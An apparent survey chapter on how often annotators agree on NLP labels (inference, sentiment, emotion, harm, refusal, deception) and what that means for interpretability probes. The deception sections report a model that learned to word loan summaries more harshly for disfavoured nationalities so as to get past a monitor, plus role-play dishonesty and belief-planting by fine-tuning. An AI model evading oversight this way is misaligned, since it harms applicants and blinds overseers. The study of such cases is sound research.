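For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items where only three of the original five annotators had supported the gold label. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Such rates are unsurprising after a three-to-two vote. If 60% of people favour one label and 40% another, most of a random panel of five will favour the less popular label 32% of the time.

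The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 items each. These percentages assume that no label would have changed among the items Nie and colleagues did not relabel, so the true rates are probably a little higher. A third part of their collection, ChaosNLI, gives a better idea of what to expect from data with one label per item. It covers a whole development set of 1,532 items, in which people choose the likelier of two explanations for an event. The majority label from 100 annotators differed from the single original label on 10.6% of these items.

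More labels help to separate mistakes from real differences of opinion if the annotators are careful. Nie and colleagues tested theirs before and at random points during the work, using items that nearly everyone had labelled the same way, and blocked anyone whose accuracy fell below 75%. The remaining workers' accuracy on these checks levelled off at about 92%, so around eight labels in 100 may be mistakes even on a clear item.

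Two SNLI items show the difference. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The original panel voted three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The other seven could all have made mistakes. In the second item, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person "is falling to safety". The 100 labels split 50–50 between entailment and neutral, which carelessness cannot explain. The larger panel corrected the gold label for the first item and showed that neither label should be treated as gold for the second.

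Even when an item's five original labels match, other annotators may disagree. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items whose original labels were unanimous. The average entropy, which is zero when all labels match, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the disputed SNLI items.

### Sentiment

Mozetič and colleagues studied 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages, which annotators had labeled negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets had two labels, either from one person at different times or from two people. In the alpha values below, a disagreement between positive and negative is weighted four times as heavily as one between neutral and either extreme.

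| Tweets | Same annotator twice | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Polish | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Slovenian | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Bulgarian | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Albanian | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The other five languages had one annotator each, with self-agreement from 0.61 to 0.78, the highest being Russian. A probe trained on the Russian labels would still learn one person's judgments of sentiment.

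One person labelled over 95% of the Spanish tweets, and did so very inconsistently, so the agreement figures don't show that Spanish tweets are more ambiguous than English ones. Two annotators labelled more than 90% of the German tweets. Their self-agreement was 0.59 and 0.76, both much higher than the agreement between annotators, so they were probably applying different standards. Mozetič and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, an alpha above 0.6 for self-agreement and above 0.4 between annotators.

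In the row for Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, the combined self-agreement of 0.76 is almost no guide to the Serbian labels. Self-agreement for Serbian was 0.21, measured on only 182 tweets. One annotator labelled all the Croatian and Bosnian tweets, with self-agreement of 0.78 and 0.72 respectively, so the figure for agreement between two annotators comes entirely from Serbian.

Most disagreements in the better datasets involve the neutral label. Pairs of annotators differed on 32.5% of English tweets, but only 3.4% were labeled positive by one and negative by the other. For German the figures were 50.3% and 2.6%. People can usually tell praise from complaint, but they differ over how strong a feeling has to be to count as positive or negative.

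Some interpretability studies use the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences and phrases from film reviews. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a single direction running from negative to positive, and removing it eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy on the treebank. Three people rated each phrase on a slider, and the standard release combines their ratings into one score. A popular version with only positive and negative labels also leaves out neutral sentences. If much of the disagreement about film reviews involves neutral sentences, as it does with tweets, then leaving them out removes much of that disagreement. Researchers using this version also can't test whether a sentiment direction handles mild or mixed opinions as people do.

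CEBaB, a set of short restaurant reviews of the kind Klein used, has separate labels for food, service, ambiance and noise, as well as overall ratings. Several people labelled each review, so a researcher can calculate agreement for each aspect. A pooled figure would be less useful because easy agreement on one aspect could hide disagreement on another. For example, many reviews never mention noise, and annotators should easily agree on that even if they disagree about what counts as good service.

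### Emotion

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes and found emotion processing concentrated in particular layers across several model families. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) studied emotion in language models layer by layer, using a corpus of 400,000 utterances balanced across emotions. Balancing gives rare emotions more weight than they have in ordinary text, and these are often the emotions annotators agree on least.

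GoEmotions reports agreement in the most detail. It contains 58,009 Reddit comments, and annotators could choose one or more of 27 emotions, or "neutral". Three people labelled each comment, and two more labelled it if no two of the three had chosen the same emotion. To calculate kappa, Demszky and colleagues drew two people's labels at random for each comment and treated each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question.

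Kappa was 0.75 for gratitude, 0.56 for love and 0.47 for both amusement and admiration. No other emotion reached 0.4. Sadness, anger and joy were all between 0.30 and 0.34, annoyance and approval were at 0.19, and grief was lowest at 0.10. The average over the 27 emotions was 0.29, which is far too low as an estimate of reliability for the gratitude labels and too high for more than half of the others.

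Since kappa for a rare label is close to its confirmation rate, a second annotator will confirm a "grief" label only about one time in ten. Rarity only partly explains the low agreement, because fear is also uncommon and has a kappa of 0.39, while annoyance is common and has a lower one. These values may overstate agreement on emotions, because after pilot rounds Demszky and colleagues dropped several, such as boredom and calmness, that annotators seldom chose or could not agree on. All the annotators were native English speakers from India, so the figures do not show how well people from different countries would agree.

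The same dataset can seem reliable or unreliable depending on which agreement rate is reported. At least two annotators chose the same emotion or "neutral" for 94% of the comments. But Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found that all annotators chose the same label for only 13.6%. They partly agreed on 80.0%, and no two annotators shared a label on 6.3%.

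Inoshita and colleagues then tested whether language models vary in their answers as people do. They took 2,000 comments, a quarter with full agreement and a quarter with none, and collected 40 answers per comment from each of GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. For every comment, they compared the distribution of a model's labels with that of people's labels, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The average distance ranged from 0.45 for Qwen3-8B to 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, scored 0.30 after training on GoEmotions.

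Part of that distance comes from having so few human labels. If readers in general are evenly split between two emotions, the labels from three readers will be about 0.09 away from the true distribution on average, because three people cannot split evenly. But the models did badly even where all the annotators agreed, with distances between 0.31 and 0.56, against 0.10 for the trained RoBERTa. The variation in a model's answers also correlated only weakly with human disagreement, at 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. All four are small models, so stronger ones may do better.

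The models agreed most with people on emotions with obvious vocabulary. For gratitude, the correlation between a model's labels and people's was at least 0.63 for every model, while for nervousness it never exceeded 0.13. Three of the models also chose "disapproval" more often than people did, by 16 to 27 percentage points. An interpretability researcher who replaces human annotators with a model may therefore get good labels for gratitude but poor ones for emotions that depend on context. Even for gratitude, people, models and probes could all agree because of a word like "thanks".

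Statistical correction helped only a little. Inoshita and colleagues used some of the human labels to adjust each model's frequencies. The best method reduced the distance by 12% to 14% for three of the models and slightly increased it for Qwen3-8B.

Annotators can still disagree about emotion labels when they have context. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon et al., 2026), four people relabeled 200 utterances from each of four dialogue datasets, and the original label was counted as a fifth opinion. Kappa was 0.43 for MELD, 0.29 for DailyDialog, 0.27 for IEMOCAP and 0.14 for EmoryNLP. At least four of the five labels matched for only 35% of utterances, most of them neutral. The samples covered every emotion in each dataset, so they may contain more hard cases than ordinary dialogue.

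MELD and EmoryNLP both use scenes from the television series *Friends* and have seven labels, but kappa was three times as high for MELD. MELD's labels are familiar ones such as anger, fear and joy, while EmoryNLP's include "peaceful" and "powerful", which annotators rarely agreed on. The MELD annotators also had information beyond the text, so the labels are not the only difference.

Readers can agree perfectly and still be wrong about what the writer felt. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, using the GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each post. Kappa between the writers' labels and the readers' majority labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Averaged over emotions, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race found 29% of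 the emotions that writers reported, and readers with different backgrounds found 24%. The language models in the study found 50%, and about the same share of their labels were false alarms as for the human readers.

GoEmotions asked annotators to label the emotion the writer expressed, but the labels record the emotion that readers inferred. A probe trained on those labels can support a claim that a model represents how a comment comes across to readers, but showing that it represents what the writer felt requires labels from the writers.

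## Agreement rates for toxicity, harm and deception labels

Annotators usually agree about whether a model refused a request, but less often about whether a request or a reply is harmful. Even perfect agreement on deception labels would not show that the labels are correct.

### Harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals

"Harmful" can describe a user's request or a model's reply, and the two labels often differ. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 6,000 prompts. About 53% of the prompts carried a malicious label, but only 509 prompts led even one model to give a harmful reply. Two people and a language model judged a sample of 1,050 prompt-reply pairs. Their labels matched the prompts' original labels only 57% to 63% of the time, with kappa between 0.17 and 0.27. Most of the mismatches were malicious requests that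 received safe replies, so they are not annotation errors. A researcher who trains a probe on prompt labels therefore can't use it to claim that a model represents harm in its own replies.

The three annotators agreed with each other much more. All three gave the same label to 90% of the pairs, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.72. But one annotator marked 161 pairs as harmful and another only 103, so the second could have agreed with at most 64% of the first's harmful labels. The paper's preferred measure, Randolph's kappa, is 0.87 here because it sets chance agreement at 50% however rare harmful replies are. Like AC1, it is a poor guide to agreement on the rare label.

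*WildGuard* (2024) introduced a safety classifier of the same name and a test set of 1,725 prompt-reply pairs. Three people labelled each pair. Fleiss's kappa was 0.72 for whether the reply was a refusal, 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the reply was harmful. Refusals are probably easier to agree on because they tend to use stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", while harm depends on what someone could do with the reply.

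*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used the WildGuard classifier to calculate all its refusal rates. To check it, three of the paper's authors labelled replies to XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that look similar. WildGuard matched the authors' consensus on 96.3% of replies (kappa 0.93), and a search for typical refusal phrases matched it on 90.0% (kappa 0.80). But both comparisons leave out the replies on which the authors disagreed. It is fairer to compare WildGuard with each author separately, and its agreement with them fell within the range of their agreement with one another.

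Agreement about whether requests are harmful depends heavily on which requests annotators see. To find difficult prompts for *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained a group of classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, a dataset from the WildGuard project, and selected prompts that the group gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Annotators then described what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale. Most disagreements were by one point, but kappa was only 0.55 when the scale was reduced to safe and harmful. The new labels matched WildGuardMix for 72% of prompts, and the mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts, which disguise a request, for instance as fiction.

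The prompts were chosen for difficulty, so the other 28% is not an estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset. But researchers often use such prompts to check whether a probe tracks harmful intent or only alarming vocabulary, and the labels on these prompts are the least reliable.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a set of Arabic safety prompts, shows that agreement about requests can be much higher. Two annotators agreed about harmfulness on 94.4% of 500 prompts, with a kappa of 0.82 (interval 0.75 to 0.88). The project used one annotator for each of the remaining 10,254 prompts. At the same rate of disagreement, a second annotator would have given a different harmfulness label to about 570 of them.

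### Hate speech and preferences between replies

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three annotators labeled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Fleiss's kappa was 0.50 for all samples combined. It averaged 0.67 across languages, but only 0.49 across samples from different English-speaking countries, where it ranged from 0.39 to 0.61. These labels are the closest in this section to the Jigsaw toxicity labels that many probes use.

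Annotators in the study also labelled scams, which were rare and hard to label consistently. To see whether this affected a result about scams, the researchers repeated the analysis with different thresholds, from one annotator flagging a tweet as a scam to all three flagging it. A researcher with several toxicity labels per comment could likewise retrain a probe at each threshold.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers use to train models to prefer some replies over others. The auditors labelled replies as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable, then relabelled 400 of them to measure agreement, which gave a kappa of 0.50. The paper describes the totals as somewhat reassuring because they barely changed. For example, one round had 184 unhelpful replies and the other 183. But totals can match even when many individual labels differ.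 With these label frequencies, a kappa of 0.50 means that the two rounds differed on about 30% of the replies. One annotator labelled a reply to "What is the gayest thing you've ever seen?" as harmful, while the other labelled it unhelpful.

Annotators choosing the better of two replies may weigh accuracy, brevity and tone differently. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed less than a quarter of it to pure error. Most major public preference datasets store only one label per example, because either one person labelled it or the developers combined several opinions. A researcher who uses these datasets to look for a "good reply" direction can't tell which preferences were close.

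| Label | Dataset or study | Annotators | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | SalamahBench, 500 prompts | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.82 |
| Refusal | WildGuard test set | 3 | Fleiss's kappa | 0.72 |
| Harmful reply | *Separating Prompt Harmfulness*, 1,050 pairs | 2 people, 1 language model | Fleiss's kappa | 0.72 |
| Harmful request | WildGuard test set | 3 | Fleiss's kappa | 0.55 |
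| Harmful request | Ferrao and colleagues, difficult prompts | At least 2 for 225 prompts | Cohen's kappa | 0.55 |
| Harmful reply | WildGuard test set | 3 | Fleiss's kappa | 0.50 |
| Harmful, unhelpful or acceptable reply | Helpful and Harmless, 400 replies | 2 rounds | Cohen's kappa | 0.50 |
| Hateful, offensive or neutral tweet | Hate speech moderation study | 3 | Fleiss's kappa | 0.50 |
| Better of two replies | MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | Several | Examples with disagreement | Over 30% |

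### How agreement changes with the model

Agreement about harm also depends on which model wrote the replies. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 people wrote 726 prompts, half text only and half with images, meant to provoke harmful replies. Another 17 people rated four models' replies from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") and marked whether each reply they rated 1 was a blanket refusal. Alpha was 0.80 for all replies, but only 0.53 for replies from Claude Sonnet 3.5.

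Pooling the models' replies raises alpha. Annotators rated about 62% of Pixtral 12B's replies as harmful but only about 11% of Claude's, and they can tell a typical Pixtral reply from a typical Claude reply more easily than they can rank Claude's replies against each other. A researcher who studies one model's activations therefore needs the alpha for that model.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix gave the same prompts to four newer models and had 12 people rate the replies. They also reported exact agreement and AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales.

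| Model | Alpha, 2025 paper | Alpha, 2026 paper | AC2 | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 79% |
| Qwen Omni | – | 0.91 | 0.87 | 67% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 60% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 46% |
| Pixtral Large | – | 0.62 | 0.78 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.36 | 0.96 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 64% |
| GPT-5 | – | 0.28 | 0.93 | 62% |

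Both papers include disagreement matrices, which show how often each pair of ratings occurs among the disagreements. In more than half of the disagreements in the 2025 matrix for Claude Sonnet 3.5, one annotator rated the reply as a refusal and another rated it as harmless engagement with the request, so both agreed that it was harmless. In the later paper's counts, only 13% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings were refusals, against 63% for GPT-4o, which had the highest agreement. These counts don't support Van Doren and Ford's explanation that Claude's frequent refusals caused its low alpha. Claude's refusals may instead have been harder to recognise, perhaps because they came with explanations or advice.

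Refusals can't explain the result for GPT-5, because they account for only 33 of its 8,712 ratings. About 73% of the ratings were "not at all harmful" and 14% were "mildly harmful". The matrix shows that most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. Two ratings drawn at random from the GPT-5 data would match about 56% of the time, and annotators' ratings of the same reply matched only slightly more often, at 62%. AC2 is high because annotators rarely differed by much, and alpha is low because they hardly agreed on which replies were worse than others.

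Ford and colleagues attribute the gap to AC2 penalising near misses lightly. Alpha for ordered scales does much the same, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two measures correct for chance. The pattern is reversed for Pixtral 12B, where annotators more often differed by several points, but the replies varied so much in harmfulness that the ratings still separated them fairly well. The Pixtral ratings would therefore be more useful than the GPT-5 ratings for finding a harm direction, despite their lower AC2.

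The two papers also report different alphas for the same models. Claude Sonnet 3.5's alpha fell from 0.53 to 0.28 between the papers, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.82 to 0.94, although both papers report 47,408 ratings for the first four models. Such a change could occur if only one analysis treated refusals as a separate point on the scale. Small differences between models in either column deserve little weight.

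### Automated safety judges

Many studies replace human annotators with automated judges, which are classifiers or language models that label replies. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) asked five models 346 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles to draw on, and ran three safety classifiers on the replies. Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48.

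The paper also reports a four-way Fleiss's kappa of 0.56, but the fourth "rater" is a label for whether the reply answered the question accurately, so the figure mixes judgements of harm with judgements of accuracy. WildGuard's agreement with that label was 0.67, about the same as its agreement with LlamaGuard.

The classifiers flagged similar shares of replies overall, between 14% and 20%, but differed sharply by topic. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of replies about fraud, while LlamaGuard flagged 15% and WildGuard 16%. For chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33%, LlamaGuard 16% and WildGuard 19%. ShieldGemma's policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and fraud does not clearly fall under any of them. Different definitions of harm probably cause much of the disagreement, and averaging the three classifiers would not remove it.

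In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models answer yes-or-no questions about replies written by GPT-4o-mini. Some replies concerned violence, crime and similar topics, and others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people. The table shows the range of alpha across six languages for three of the questions.

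| Question | Violence and crime | Regulated advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.05 to 0.60 |
| Is the reply safe? | 0.42 to 0.61 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Is the reply helpful? | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.19 to 0.37 |

Pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict for 74% to 79% of the replies about regulated advice, yet alpha was about zero. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled most of these replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. If five judges label every reply safe and a sixth labels 80% of them unsafe, pairs of judges agree 73% of the time on average, but alpha is below zero. A single judge with a different standard can account for most of the result, and calculating agreement separately for each pair would reveal that judge.

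A judge can also apply its standard inconsistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the Hindi version of one reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labeled the English original safe, though it lacked the same warning.

In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), GPT-4o labelled 60,000 replies in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and 18 bilingual annotators checked 5% of them. Average kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64, close to the 0.67 between annotators. Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators ranged from 0.56 for deliberately tricky prompts to 0.71 for requests for harmful instructions, and from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. In a separate analysis of 400 replies, GPT-4o labelled 33 unsafe replies as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe.

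By this measure, GPT-4o agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with each other. But the annotators followed guidelines modelled on the judge's instructions, so the kappa measures how similarly they applied one rule, not whether the rule is good. Those instructions define factually incorrect replies as unsafe, so naming the wrong capital of Kerala counts as unsafe. A probe trained on the labels could therefore get part of its score by detecting factual errors.

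Judges with different instructions can also make the same mistake. Indira Saravanan and Fraser read replies that answered harmful questions accurately but had not been judged harmful. They found some that the judges probably should have flagged, typically about historical events or nonviolent crimes. Checking such cases requires evidence from outside the panel, such as an expert's assessment of what a reader could do with the reply.

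### What a deception label has to establish

The question of correctness is harder for deception. Smith and colleagues give examples of each of their three problems with labelling strategic deception.

The first is to tell strategic deception from a conditioned response. They discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decision. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries could be identical either way. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation, for example by changing what the model is told about the monitor, and see whether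 its behaviour adapts.

Role-play is the second problem. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security incident and has to answer the president's questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, and its reply included stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice. Under MASK's rule, this reply is dishonest because it contradicts facts in the prompt, but the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had likely written various prompts, it often guessed an AI researcher for MASK prompts but rarely for prompts from real applications.

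The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. An annotator who knows the truth might label its later claims to be Qwen as lies. But the researchers found it very difficult to make Gemini give up this identity, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended its MASK roles. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which counts against the idea that it was simply obeying the system prompt. The researchers conclude that the prompt seems to have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claims to be Qwen were sincere.

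### Perfect agreement on an unsupported label

One example, from an early version of the Harm Pressure dataset that has since been revised, has a labelling rule that leaves almost no room for disagreement. The prompt is a multiple-choice question about a virus. The user says that the right answer will help build a biological weapon and a wrong one will prevent it, and demands a single letter in reply. The rule labels the reply deceptive if the model answers wrongly but gets the question right without the claim about the weapon, so two annotators with an answer key should reach a kappa of 1.

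Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter but then kept writing. In one reply, it explained that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would have no reason to add this. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was inclined both to refuse and to follow the instruction to reply with one letter, and that the wrong answer was a compromise. They allow that Gemma may instead have been trying to deceive but couldn't suppress its usual disclaimer. Other models might behave differently.

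Perfect agreement between the two annotators, or among a hundred more, would not help to choose between these explanations. All of the annotators would be applying the same rule to the same letter, and neither the rule nor the letter contains information about what the model was trying to do.

Smith and colleagues give a general reason why such labels are hard to support. An observer who knows either an agent's beliefs or its aims can often infer the other from its actions. For an animal, hunger or fear is usually a reasonable guess at the aim. For a language model, both are uncertain, so several combinations of beliefs and aims can explain the same reply. Annotators may all choose the same combination because it would be the most natural explanation if a person had given the reply.

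### Ways around the problem

The most direct alternative is to label deception using the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, annotators have good grounds for the label, and Smith and colleagues consider this approach sound for the models they discuss. However, annotators would label as honest any deception the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. A probe trained and tested on these labels could score well by detecting explicit talk of deceiving someone, and the test would not show whether it also detects deception the model doesn't mention.

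Researchers can also train a model to hold a known false belief, for instance by fine-tuning it on invented documents that treat the belief as true. They then know what they tried to teach, but they still have to check whether the model believes it. Smith and colleagues cite work in which this training sometimes failed, especially with implausible beliefs.

Researchers can also study models that act as agents, since an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence of deception than a second statement. But behaviour in realistic tasks has more possible explanations. A detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but they point out that testing it requires some strategic cases with trustworthy labels.

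Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by labeling whether a model is stating something it believes to be false, rather than whether it is deceiving someone. Many experiments with truth probes aim for this kind of narrower label. Annotators don't have to establish a motive, and examples are easier to produce. In an ordinary factual conversation, a researcher can check the model's belief by asking the same question in several ways and seeing whether the answers are consistent.

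But the narrower label still depends on what the model believes. A model that says something false may be mistaken, or it may have learned to give that answer whenever a trigger appears. If it is playing a character, annotators need a rule for whether fiction counts as false. The label also misses deception by selective emphasis, as in the loan summaries, which could mislead the monitor without containing a false sentence. Asking the model repeatedly is least reliable when it is keeping up a lie, because its other answers in that conversation may be false too. The researcher then has to ask in a different conversation and assume that the model believes the same thing in both, which the Qwen example shows is not always safe.

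## How to find out why annotators disagree

An agreement rate shows how often annotators differ, but deciding what to do about the labels also requires knowing why. The table separates four causes. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses the second example, and the others are illustrations from *From Ground Truth to Measurement*.

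| Cause | Sentence to label | Why the labels differ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth." | A distracted annotator marks a true claim as false | Correct the label, shorten the sessions |
| Unclear instructions | "How did you get your hands on this object?" | Annotators must say whether it follows from a text, and no rule covers questions | Add a rule |
| Ambiguous item | "Oh, that's just perfect." | It may be sincere or sarcastic | Supply context, or record both readings |
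| Different standards | "You're being ridiculous." | Annotators understand it the same way but differ on what counts as offensive | Decide whose standard the label should follow, or keep both |

The causes of disagreement can overlap. If a rule against "offensive language" doesn't say whether a lesson may quote such language, the instructions seem to have a gap. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that closing such a gap often means choosing between values. Annotators who would have chosen differently may then follow the rule without agreeing with it.

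### Repeat the labelling

An annotator with a firm standard should give an item the same label twice, while one who is guessing or distracted often won't. Abercrombie and colleagues, whose two rounds of labelling were two weeks apart, combine self-agreement and agreement between annotators in a matrix:

| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-agreement** | Different standards | Straightforward item |
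| **Low self-agreement** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work | Systematic errors, or values that changed between rounds |

Earlier annotators had disagreed on all 200 items placed in the matrix, yet 40% of the items landed in the "straightforward" cell. Another 36.5% landed in the "ambiguous" cell, 14.5% in the "different standards" cell and 9% in the remaining cell. These shares depend on the cutoff between high and low agreement.

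To test the matrix, two trained researchers read the items and labelled each one straightforward, ambiguous or subjective. Their labels had no significant relation to the items' positions in the matrix (p = 0.26), but the test was weak because agreement between the researchers was low. Their kappa was 0.47 for natural language inference, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora, where annotators decide whether a word such as "it" refers to anything. An item's position in the matrix is therefore a reason to look at the item more closely, but it doesn't establish why annotators disagreed.

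The gap between self-agreement and agreement between annotators is more informative than the individual cells. If annotators had no stable differences, everyone's label for an item would be a random draw from the same distribution, and people would match their own earlier labels as often as they matched someone else's. When they match their own more often, the cause is either stable differences between people or memory of the first round. Across the four tasks, self-agreement was only 7.5 percentage points higher than agreement between annotators, so inconsistency within individuals could account for most of the disagreement.

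The gap was 14 points for natural language inference, 6 for both offensive language and sentiment, and 4 for anaphora. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected the opposite, that people would hold firmer personal views about offence than about inference. The ranking is tentative because the study used only 50 items per task and 16 annotators, but it does show that a researcher can't infer from the topic alone which labels depend on personal standards.

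Repetition can't separate slips from ambiguity. A careless annotator and a careful one faced with an ambiguous sentence will both change their answers.

### Ask for reasons, then review them

Researchers can distinguish between causes of disagreement if they know the annotators' reasons. One inference item describes a place as "not large enough", though about 40,000 people squeezed into it. Three annotators decided that the text implies the place "doesn't hold many people", and two decided that the text contradicts this. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that some annotators relied on the phrase "not large enough" and others on the number. They sorted several hundred items into ten categories of disagreement by reading the texts, but acknowledge that they could not be certain what annotators had in mind.

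In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked annotators to explain the labels they chose, collecting 1,415 explanations for 122 inference items. The explanations confirmed that people interpret the same text in systematically different ways. People also sometimes chose the same label for different reasons, so annotators who agree on a label may still disagree about the text.

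*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses annotators' explanations to find labelling errors. Four annotators labelled 500 inference items and gave a reason for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. Two months later, all four judged whether each explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. If annotators reject their own earlier reasoning, the label was probably a mistake. If they still accept it, and another annotator's reason for a different label also makes sense, both labels are defensible.

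This procedure can give the wrong result, because an annotator may reject a clumsy explanation of a good label or accept a fluent explanation of a bad one. Oesterling and colleagues add that people often can't report how they reached a decision and may invent a reason afterwards. Explanations also take much longer to collect than labels, so *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write and check them. This changes what the test measures, because a model may find a good reason for a label that the original annotator chose by accident.

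Researchers can also find errors by reviewing the disagreements themselves. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages answer detailed questions about what Reddit comments imply. They then analysed the answers that seemed to conflict, and found that these often reflected defensible alternative interpretations rather than noise. When annotators review their own disagreements, some may accept a colleague's mistake out of politeness. Hiding who gave each answer, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

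### Clarify the instructions

If disagreement comes from a gap in the instructions, filling the gap should reduce it. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tried this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, on a task where three people identified texts about an adversary's domestic politics. The new instructions defined the category more clearly, listed what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

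The three coders were the paper's authors, who had written the new rules and already knew the texts, which may explain some of the increase. But most of the recent language models, which had only the written rules, also agreed with the coders more under the new instructions. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

A rise in agreement doesn't show that the new labels are better. Nakamura and colleagues warn that telling annotators to put every unclear case in one category may raise agreement while making the labels less valid. After changing the instructions, a researcher should reread some of the items whose labels changed and check whether the new labels are closer to the intended concept.

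### Compare groups of annotators

Disagreement that remains after these steps may correspond to differences between groups of annotators. If it does, annotators should agree more within groups than across them. A researcher can shuffle the group memberships many times to see how large a difference in agreement arises by chance.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveyed more than 110 papers on annotator disagreement and found that the value of comparing annotators by background depends on the task. Political and racial attitudes correlate with toxicity judgements, including those of African American English. Community insiders label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. But demographic attributes do not consistently explain the labels for word similarity, sentiment and natural language inference. Yung and colleagues also note that researchers have not linked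 disagreement about discourse relations to demographics.

Even where groups differ on average, group membership is a poor predictor of any one person's judgement. One study in the survey found that people's moral values affected their judgements of offensiveness more than their region or cultural background did. A researcher who records only age, gender and nationality could find no group differences and wrongly conclude that annotators share a standard.

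### A statistical framework for the causes

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a way to estimate several causes of disagreement at once by dividing the influences on a label into four parts. Item difficulty affects everyone who labels the item. Annotator bias is a person's stable tendency across items, such as leniency. Situational noise covers passing influences such as fatigue. Differing interpretations are stable differences in what people believe the correct label to be ($\delta_{ij}$ in the opening section's formula).

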